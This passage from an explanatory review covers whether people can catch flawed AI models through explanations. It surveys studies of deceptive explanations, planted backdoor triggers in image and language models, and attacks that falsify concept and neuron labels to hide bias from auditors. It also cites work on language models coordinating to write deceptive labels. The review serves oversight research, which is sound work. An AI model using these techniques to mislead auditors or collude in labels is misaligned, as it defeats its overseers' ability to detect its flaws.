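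People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. They also rated the model as less fair on race (3.9 out of 7, against 4.8 in both other groups), but Correll and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. Showing people less information was not a good safeguard either, since only three people across all three groups partly worked out what the model was using, and nobody worked it out fully.

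Long explanations that contain almost no information can also change what people do. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose a route on a map that showed the travel time for each one. An AI then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they could choose again. Forty-four changed their minds at least once. One explanation was a rambling account of topography and the timing of traffic signals, and another compared the recommended route only with slower ones. With these two explanations, people changed their choice more than 43% of the time. When the AI made a bad recommendation but listed the routes by speed in a table, they did so only 10.7% of the time.

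Some of the people who switched may not have been fooled. A driver could reasonably assume that a navigation system has traffic information that the map doesn't show, and these participants lost nothing by taking the slower route. But at the end, 88% of them chose to have one of the AIs installed in their car, and the most popular was the one that rambled.

### What made readers suspicious

The law students objected to race when they could see it. In other studies, people became more suspicious when they already knew something about the answer. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people who said they had relied on their own knowledge gave right answers an average trust score of 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47, a gap about twenty times the one among people who relied on the explanation. But participants said they relied on their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. They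 also trusted wrong answers to easy questions about one point less than wrong answers to hard ones. This is a problem for oversight, because people usually want an explanation of a model when they can't easily check its answers.

In Danry and colleagues' GPT-3 study, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with deceptive reasons. The researchers also found no significant protection from a high score on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question their first, intuitive answer.

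People may also resist an AI's advice because they prefer their own opinion, without noticing anything wrong with its explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, and then saw the predictions of an AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw "bogus" explanations, in which ChatGPT wrote a justification around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 without.

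The difference between 7 and 10 is well within chance, so it doesn't show that bogus explanations made people more cautious. Across both groups, people switched on average in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 people answered those questions. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, even though participants had been told that the AI had information only about the artist, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants who commented on the explanations pointed out this obvious clue, though one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other.

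The route experiment may have had the opposite result because people expect a machine to know more about roads than they do, while most people trust their own taste in songs. Neither study tested this explanation.

Some flaws in the explanations themselves did make people less trusting. In the GPT-3 study, people were less likely to believe a false headline if the deceptive reason didn't logically support the verdict, though the same flaw made no significant difference when the AI wrongly called a true headline false. An AI that flattered people by praising their "discerning taste" in routes changed their choice only 18% of the time, and Fan and colleagues found that flattering explanations generally earned less trust than neutral ones. Numbers had mixed effects. Masters and colleagues had little success with an explanation full of formulas, but Fan and colleagues found that citations and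 statistics were among the most convincing kinds of evidence. A competent deceiver can avoid bad logic and flattery, so their absence is only weak evidence that an explanation is honest.

Reviewers might do better if they also saw the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so the study did not test deliberate deception. Counting each rejected answer as flagged gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each of the study's five groups.

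| What people saw besides the answer | Hit rate (wrong answers rejected) | False alarm rate (right answers rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues describe the one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, which is too harsh given their own figures. People who saw only the answer could barely tell right from wrong: they rejected wrong answers just 6 percentage points more often than right ones. That gap grew to 16 points when they also saw an argument for the answer, and to 21 when they saw either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides. The arguments on both sides stood out because they raised the share of wrong answers people caught from 46% to 53%, which matters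 more to an overseer who would rather check a sound answer twice than approve a wrong one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that rise comes from about seven judgments.

In this experiment the researchers commissioned both sides of the argument and had no reason to weaken either. A developer who wanted to mislead a reviewer could leave out the objections or supply weak ones, so the reviewer would have to get objections from someone else.

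## Can reviewers find a planted bias or trigger when the explanation is honest?

Reviewers can often confirm a planted flaw if they know what to look for, but they rarely discover one on their own. Several research groups have tested this by planting a flaw in a model and leaving the explanation method unchanged. A reviewer who can't find the flaw under these conditions is very unlikely to find it when the explanation has been made misleading too.

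### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws in models that estimate bone age from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays and name dog breeds. They altered the training pictures of one class so that a meaningless mark identified the class. In the bone-age data, for example, they put a hospital's tag on the x-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model used the mark, the researchers added it to pictures the model had put in other classes. They called a model flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the marked class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10% for any of the three marks.

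They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the important pixels, TCAV (which uses concept activation vectors), and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

When the researchers tested for each flaw by name, TCAV detected the hospital tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound models. A reviewer who didn't think to test for a hospital tag would therefore have seen nothing wrong. The researchers also tried ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats them as candidate concepts, so reviewers don't have to think of the right concept themselves. Its segmentation step picked out the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for stripes or blur.

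Heatmaps produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag on an x-ray even when the model was sound and ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map's similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the bone-age task, the four heatmap methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 for flawed models and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones. On dog breeds, the averages were 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a flaw. TCAV gave no such false alarms in the researchers' tests.

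Two hundred people then judged dog-breed models. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
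|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had received no warning. This is slightly harsh, because unwarned people with heatmaps or TCAV rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, while those without an explanation rated the two the same. But they gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure about a model has not found its flaw. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the flawed model below the middle.

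The warning also made people with TCAV less willing to recommend the sound model. Warned people without any explanation preferred the flawed model to the sound one, which makes little sense, but a difference of a single point is weak evidence. The medians also don't show what share of people rejected each model, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from them.

### What a program can find in the same kinds of explanation

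Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that such explanations often contain a lot of information about a flaw, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three marks (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the explanations of 70 flawed models from those of 70 sound ones, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

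| Explanation | Accuracy on first set of shapes | Accuracy on second set |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Concepts usually did worst, perhaps because a short list of concepts can hold less detail than a whole heatmap. On the second set, the classifier using heatmaps was right at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that had no mark and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these heatmaps that would let a person identify the flawed models.

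No human readers took part, so this reply doesn't contradict the finding that people struggled. The program also had a large advantage over a reviewer, because it had learned from dozens of models known to contain the same mark. The correlations that the paper's title calls "unknown" were unknown only to the imagined user. An auditor with one suspect model and no idea what is wrong with it could not train such a program.

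### Gender and a stand-in for gender

A reviewer can also miss a bias that the explanation shows if she doesn't know what a feature stands for. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a biased model. For some people the model used the applicant's gender, and for others it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanation was an honest bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

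Each person judged ten applicants in each of two rounds. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. In the first round, nobody mentioned fairness. People who saw the bar chart rated the model as less fair when it used gender, but the chart made no significant difference when the model used university.

The chart made decisions less equal in both cases. People who saw it accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, but about as many men. So noticing the gender bias didn't stop people from going along with it. The researchers suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions, and some written comments fit this. One person who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People still treated men and women more equally than the model did on its own.

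Before the second round, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants whose model used university also learned which colleges were associated with women. The others heard only that models can discriminate through stand-ins, with zip code standing in for race as the example.

For people without the bar chart, learning about the bias changed neither their opinion of the model nor their decisions. When they also learned about the colleges, they saw the model as unfair, but their decisions didn't become more equal. A few people had the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about gender discrimination, but didn't know how to detect it from what was on the screen.

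The disclosures worked better when people also saw the chart. When the model used university, people who learned about the bias rated the model as less fair and accepted more women, which narrowed the gap between women and men. This happened whether or not they also learned about the colleges, but only people who learned about both became more likely to cite unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. When the model used gender, people also accepted more women, but the ratio between women and men did not change significantly.

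This improvement mostly undid the harm from the chart. Goyal and colleagues found that people who had both the chart and the disclosures were better at recognising unfairness than people who had neither, but treated men and women no more equally. Everyone learned about the bias before the second round, so the study can't show how much people would have changed with practice alone.

### Picking a trigger from a list

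A biased model treats ordinary applicants unfairly, so its everyday decisions contain evidence of the bias. A trigger is harder to find because it may not occur in any data the reviewer has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" wherever it was pasted in a picture. Four were styles, and the network labelled a picture redrawn in the texture of elephant skin as "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

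Casper and colleagues first tried 16 heatmap tools. Even on pictures that contained a trigger patch, most of the tools struggled to beat a program that only marks edges. They then tested nine tools that don't need a picture with the trigger in it. Most of these create an image from scratch and adjust it until the network gives a chosen answer. If a smiley face is the hidden trigger for "bullfrog", something like a smiley face may appear in the image created for that answer.

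For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images for each trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. The tools differed a good deal:

- TABOR, which other researchers had designed to reconstruct triggers, gave no convincing evidence of success. Neither did the two tools that build images from wave patterns.
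- Images made to excite neurons inside the network were less helpful than images made to excite the output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues think this is because a trigger usually acts through many neurons at once, while each neuron also responds to irrelevant things.
- The best single tools were one that targeted the output neuron, two that used an image generator to make patches that fool the network, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural pictures with the same effect.
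- No tool was generally successful with the style triggers.

The best result was 49%, but accounts of it differ. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the "best method" of the earlier study, while *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* makes clear that the best performer was the combination of all nine tools. The 49% therefore came from people who saw every tool's images. No single tool did as well, although the combination's lead was not statistically significant. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, people recognised it about 42% of the time, since 42% plus an eighth of the remaining 58% is 49%.

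These people also had a lot of help. They knew there was a trigger, the tools were already aimed at the wrong answer it caused, one of 1,000 possible, and the correct trigger was among the eight options they chose from. An orange and white blur might be enough to pick a clownfish out of eight options, but few people would think of a clownfish from the blur alone. None of the questions concerned a clean network, so we can't tell from the study how often people would have seen a trigger where there was none. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

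### Guessing a trigger without a list

The 2024 competition came closer to real discovery because the network also contained four secret triggers, which entrants could use any means to identify. The triggers were a spoon (which made the network output "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). Five teams entered guesses, and 15 of their 20 guesses were right. Two teams identified all four triggers, two identified three and one identified only the spoon.

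The entrants did much better than the crowdworkers did with a list, but they were specialists who could work directly with the network. They also knew that there were four triggers and that all four were ordinary objects, not the troublesome styles. The least successful team guessed a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag". A network without planted triggers might well connect these things too, so the search may have found normal associations instead of the planted ones.

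Both teams with perfect scores used methods that compare the tampered network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is the closest of the five to internal labelling. It turns a word into a concept activation vector without example pictures, so an analyst can quickly test a long list of words. Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to each of the network's classes, and looked for concepts that affected the tampered network more than the clean one. This partly solves the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found with TCAV, because the reviewer no longer has to think of the hidden concept herself. But the concept must still be on the list, and a developer who has hidden a trigger is unlikely to provide a clean copy of the model.

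Entrants also submitted images or captions for the original 12 triggers, and new crowdworkers chose from eight options as before. The other team with a perfect score, led by Jieun Yun, set a new record on this test. Style triggers were still hard to identify, and Casper and colleagues suggest in their competition report that these may be too difficult for crowdworkers to interpret.

### Triggers that people could and couldn't recognise

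*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It gives detailed results for FEUD, the entry that came second with the crowdworkers. FEUD reconstructs a rough image of the trigger, describes it in words and then uses an image generator to produce a clearer version.

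| Trigger | Type | Network's wrong answer | How often the trigger works | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93% | 92% |
| Sandwich | Object | Cellphone | 37% | 88% |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | 31% | 85% |
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Bullfrog | 96% | 82% |
| Donut | Object | Spoonbill | 43% | 76% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98% | 45% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96% | 27% |
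| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin | 82% | 5% |
| Apple | Object | Bucket | 39% | 3% |

The average was 45%, but the range was very wide. A trigger's strength did not predict whether people could recognise it. The elephant-skin style always fooled the network but hardly anyone recognised it, while the sandwich worked only 37% of the time and most people recognised it.

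For the last three triggers in the table, people did much worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the images must have steered them towards a wrong option, even though nobody had tampered with the explanations. FEUD described the elephant-skin trigger as a plate of food with bananas, perhaps because it had reconstructed the network's wrong answer, "ice cream", instead of the trigger.

An explanation can also be useful to an expert without being clear to a layperson. FEUD came second, so crowdworkers recognised fewer than 45% of the triggers from Nicolson's captions, even though Nicolson had identified all four secret triggers. The two tests weren't equally hard, since only the crowdworkers' test included styles.

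The TrojAI programme also had false alarms. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts on their own that behave much like planted triggers, and these often set off the programme's automatic detectors. Reese and colleagues call for more work on telling natural faults from malicious ones, and for detection methods whose findings people can interpret.

They also tested whether a sparse autoencoder could isolate a trigger inside a language model. The model answered questions about a text, but if the word "playfully" appeared anywhere in the prompt, it gave that word as its answer. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers, and did the same for a clean model. Many features seemed to have sensible meanings, such as quantity or music.

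If a feature had represented the trigger, adding "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the tampered model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the harmless word "talkative" did too, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any feature represented the trigger. They compared only one tampered model with one clean one, so this is weak evidence that autoencoders can't find triggers in general.

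The researchers had much more success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They tested these on a different set of tampered language models, using labelled examples of inputs that did and didn't set off the trigger. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the median score for a trigger's best layer was 0.993. But the researchers could label those examples only because they already knew the trigger. An overseer who also knew it could use a probe to detect inputs that set it off, but wouldn't need one to discover it.

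## How do internal parts get their labels, and how can the labels be falsified?

Concept bottleneck models learn their labels during training, when someone could also plant a hidden trigger. Other networks get their labels after training, from examples. An overseer who reads such a label is relying on the examples, the model and whoever wrote the label. Researchers have falsified labels by changing the examples or the model, often too slightly for a person to see. Labels can also be wrong when everyone is honest, because a name that fits the examples that activate a part most strongly may not describe what the part does.

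### From concept pictures to a score

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the method Kim and colleagues used for stripes and zebras. The analyst starts with a name, then uses pictures of the concept and random pictures to look for a direction that matches it. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in some of the researchers' tests. The overseer has to trust that those pictures show the concept and little else. When the researchers built a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because executives wear suits.

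A simple classifier finds a flat boundary between the two sets of pictures' activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. The overseer is trusting the network here, because the network's activations determine where v points.

For each photograph x of a zebra, the analyst calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along v:

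S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network's calculation, which turns them into the zebra score. ∇h lists how much that score rises for a small increase in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (all class inputs)

Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.8, 0.6). If ∇h for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2), then S is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28, so a little more "stripedness" would make the network more confident that the photograph shows a zebra. If ten photographs give 0.28, 0.31, 0.12, 0.40, 0.05, 0.22, 0.18, 0.09, −0.02 and −0.13, the TCAV score is 0.8 because eight of the ten values are positive. A value of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.40, so a high score shows a consistent effect but not necessarily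 a strong one. Some researchers report the average of S instead, which is 0.15 here.

A direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5. Kim and colleagues recompute a vector with new random pictures and test the scores against that value. In one layer, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras. The researchers also removed the captions from the pictures that had confused readers of saliency maps, to find out what each network relied on. TCAV scores closely matched what they found, so the method can work well when the examples really show the named concept.

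### Tampering with the concept pictures

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered only the pictures of stripes, not the network or the pictures of zebras. No pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The average effect of stripes on the zebra score fell from between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the layer, to between 0.17 and 0.44. Random noise reduced it much less, to between 0.61 and 0.67. These are averages of S, so they don't show for how many zebras the effect of stripes was still positive.

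Tampering could also make an irrelevant concept look important. Altered pictures of corgis made dogs appear to matter when a network recognised honeycombs. A deceiver may not need access to the overseer's model. Striped pictures altered to mislead one network also lowered the scores in seven of the eight layers tested in two networks of different designs. But the effect was uneven, and in one layer the importance of scales for recognising a green snake barely fell.

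Kim and colleagues suggested checking a vector by generating a picture that matches it. Brown and Kvinge tried this with their falsified vectors. The pictures had odd colours but still resembled the original concepts, so this check would probably not have exposed the tampering. Brown and Kvinge didn't test whether people would notice anything wrong with the pictures or the scores.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the random pictures matter as much as the concept pictures. In one simple version of the method, v is the average activation for the concept pictures minus the average for the random pictures. Suppose the striped pictures average (3, 1) and the random ones (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). If someone swaps the random pictures for a set that averages (3, 0), v becomes (0, 1). For the photograph above, with ∇h of (0.5, −0.2), S changes from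 1.0 to −0.2. Stripes now seem to count against "zebra", although the network, the zebra photograph and the striped pictures have not changed. Recomputing the vector with fresh random pictures does not protect against this if the deceiver supplies all of them.

Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated a worst case by choosing directions that pushed the TCAV scores of three classes towards 0 or 1. They worked with directions inside the network, not actual pictures, and they show charts for a single layer but give no success rate. This is weaker evidence of a practical threat than the altered stripes. They didn't test human readers either.

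### Naming a neuron

A program names a neuron by looking for a concept that fits it. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes three steps that the main methods share. First, the program runs a large set of "probing" pictures through the network and finds a threshold that only the neuron's strongest responses exceed, such as the top 0.5%. It then marks the regions of each picture where the neuron's response exceeds that threshold. Finally, it compares those regions with candidate concepts and picks the best match.

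Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, measures the match between a neuron and a concept as the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Suppose the neuron marks 1,000 pixels and buses cover 1,200, with 400 in common. The match with "bus" is 400 / 1,800, or 0.22. If the next-best match is "train", at 0.15, the neuron is labeled "bus", even though 600 of the 1,000 pixels it marks are not part of a bus. The overseer has to trust the probing pictures, the list of concepts and the outlines of the buses, which another program may have drawn.

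MILAN, a newer method, writes an open-ended description of the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly. It favors words that are much more likely for these pictures than for neurons in general, which discourages descriptions that would fit almost anything. It doesn't need a fixed list of concepts, but the overseer has to trust the captioning model that writes the description.

Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who uses probing pictures from the developer to look for neurons that respond to particular skin colours. A developer with a biased model would have a reason to doctor those pictures. The researchers altered at most 10% of the pictures, changing each pixel by no more than 4 of 255 levels. This changed between 96% and 99% of the names that Network Dissection gave to neurons in the upper layers of two networks. In the lowest layers, 52% of the names changed in one network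 and 76% in the other.

Giving a neuron a particular false name was harder. Even with slightly larger changes, the researchers managed this for at most 57% of neurons in any layer of one network and 46% in the other. In one case, they changed a neuron's name from "bus" to "bed" by altering 4% of the pictures. "Bed" was the best match, but its score was only 0.17, so an auditor who saw the score as well as the name would have had some reason to doubt it. Names for colours and textures were also harder to change than names for objects and scenes.

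Accidental damage can change labels too. When Srivastava and colleagues added faint random noise to every probing picture, up to 28% of MILAN's descriptions changed in the deepest layer they tested, compared with 6% of Network Dissection's labels. MILAN's figure depends on what counts as a change. The researchers' measure counted a change from "plants" to "green grass" as well as one from "birds" to "human faces", which occurred in a deliberate attack and would seriously mislead an auditor. They set the cut-off by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves and didn't test it with other readers. The network's accuracy on the doctored pictures fell by less than two percentage points, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the tampering.

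### Changing the model and keeping its answers

An auditor who brings her own pictures avoids that trick, but the developer can still tamper with the model. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, trained an image network a little further to change which pictures most activated its neurons while keeping its answers the same. In one layer, they replaced nearly all the top pictures for the neurons they displayed, with a loss of less than half a percentage point in the network's accuracy. The early layers, which detect features such as edges and colours, were harder to change.

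Another attack pushed goldfish pictures to the top of the rankings for many of a layer's neurons. A person naming these neurons from their top pictures would call them all "goldfish". But the neurons still ranked other pictures in much the same order as before. The average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.65, where 1 would mean no change. The neurons mostly worked as they had before the attack, but the few pictures an overseer would look at had changed.

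Nanfack and colleagues also used the technique to hide a bias. They took 200 neurons whose descriptions were about people and made the neurons' top pictures more balanced between men and women. The network remained about as biased as before. The gap between how often it recognised real male and female baseball players fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points. An overseer who judged fairness from the neurons' pictures would have overestimated how much the network had improved.

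The researchers also generated artificial pictures to excite the neurons, as some of the trigger-hunting tools do. These pictures barely changed after the attacks, and one still suggested cats when most of the top photographs were goldfish. A mismatch between the artificial pictures and the top photographs could alert an auditor. But the researchers didn't try to falsify the artificial pictures, and a developer who expected the comparison might be able to change both. The researchers assessed the attacks with software and by looking at examples themselves, so the experiments don't show how often an auditor would be fooled.

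### When a language model writes the labels

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this method. The researchers measured each feature's activation on 50,000 short pieces of web text and picked the 20 that activated it most. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 five of these, along with the activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and it wrote a label. An older model, GPT-3.5, was then given only the label and predicted the feature's activations on ten other pieces of text, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The label scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual activations.

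An overseer who relies on such a label trusts the collection of texts, the autoencoder, the model that wrote the label, the model that scored it, and a test weighted towards strong activations. The researchers would have preferred to use only random texts, but most features would hardly have been active in such a small sample.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores labels in several ways, which miss different errors. In "detection", a language model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. If a feature responds to the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" may do well at fuzzing, because the marks are on the right word. It should do worse at detection, because the language model would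 wrongly include texts about money. A third score measures how much the label helps a language model predict the texts that activate the feature.

Recent papers differ in how independent the scorer is from the labeler. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same Google model writes and tests the labels, though it sees texts from across the range of activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies each write labels and test the other's. Some of the test texts activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled. These texts make the test harder, because almost any label about medicine will separate medical texts from random ones. But two models can make the same mistake, and a good score shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active.

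In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three specialists check the labels of all 16,384 features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Three language models had labeled each feature, and each label had three scores. The specialists sorted the features into five classes.

| Class | What it means | Share of features, across the three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | 45–51% |
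| Noisy activation | The examples have nothing clear in common | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared spelling or word form | 0.4–7.2% |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic or tone | 1.5–4.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

These shares are rough because each specialist classified only about 100 features by hand, and a program extended their judgments to the rest. One of the researchers also classified a reference set of 233 features with help from a language model. The specialists' own classifications matched this set much better than the program's did.

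Scores alone would have been a poor filter. A program using only the scores and a measure of similarity between features correctly identified just 10% of the noisy features in the reference set, and judged 58% of them to be well explained. With the specialists' sessions, the share correctly identified rose to between 67% and 87%. The specialists mostly ignored the scores, but they also rejected too many sound labels.

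Some errors could not be seen in any single label. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The label for "state" was accurate, and only someone who compared the two features would have noticed the exception. The order in which specialists read the evidence also mattered. One of the three read a summary of the labels before the examples and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two formed their own view first and did not have to reverse any.

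Nobody was trying to deceive these specialists, but Kim, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. An overseer who uses language models both to write labels and to score them can't rule out such coordination from the scores.

### Labels that name a topic but not a function

A label drawn from the examples that activate a feature most strongly describes when the feature is active, but not what happens when the feature changes. Researchers test that by "steering", which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

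Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Gemma model whose label was about AI disclaimers, such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". When asked about its interests, the model normally included a disclaimer in 97% of its answers. Subtracting the feature at moderate strength reduced this to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which an overseer would not have expected from the label. The answers were about as fluent as before, so the change was not a sign that the model had broken down.

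A similar feature in one of Alibaba's Qwen models departed further from its label, but the evidence is weaker. Adding this "disclaimer" feature should have produced more disclaimers, but the share of answers with one fell from 87.5% to 34% at moderate strength and to zero at high strength, and the model began writing about introspection. Much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers at moderate strength passed a strict test for repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 normally. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch, partly because strong steering degraded the model's writing. Another feature, about humans and art, had roughly the effect its label suggested. The paper shows that a label can be wrong about a feature's effect, but not how often this happens.

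Features can also have a joint effect that none of their labels suggests. When the researchers suppressed three Qwen features together, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos, some answers to practical requests kept their structure but lost their content. A tomato soup recipe, for example, had headings filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions, and none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features. An overseer reading the labels one at a time would have no reason to connect these features with recipes.

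*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), measures one kind of mislabelling. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning texts are also full of phrases like "let's break down", so a feature that responds only to such a phrase would be mislabelled as a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, in several language models, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45% to 90% of the features became more active.

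That range combines strong, moderate and weak effects. In the main experiments, the share with a strong effect was between 23% and 66%. This is still a serious problem for anyone relying on a "reasoning" label, because a few words with no reasoning around them were often enough to activate the feature.

Ma and colleagues suggest that autoencoder training favours such cues. Training penalises an autoencoder for every active feature, which in a simplified model amounts to subtracting a fixed amount from the size of each part of the activation and dropping whatever falls below zero. Suppose a recurring phrase contributes 3 units in one direction, while the varied content of the reasoning has the same overall magnitude but is spread over 100 directions, typically with about 0.3 units in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.5, the phrase keeps 2.5 units and about nine tenths of the other parts disappear.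 The autoencoder can then separate reasoning texts from other texts by the phrase alone. This calculation is idealised and doesn't describe how real autoencoders train, but it fits the experimental results.

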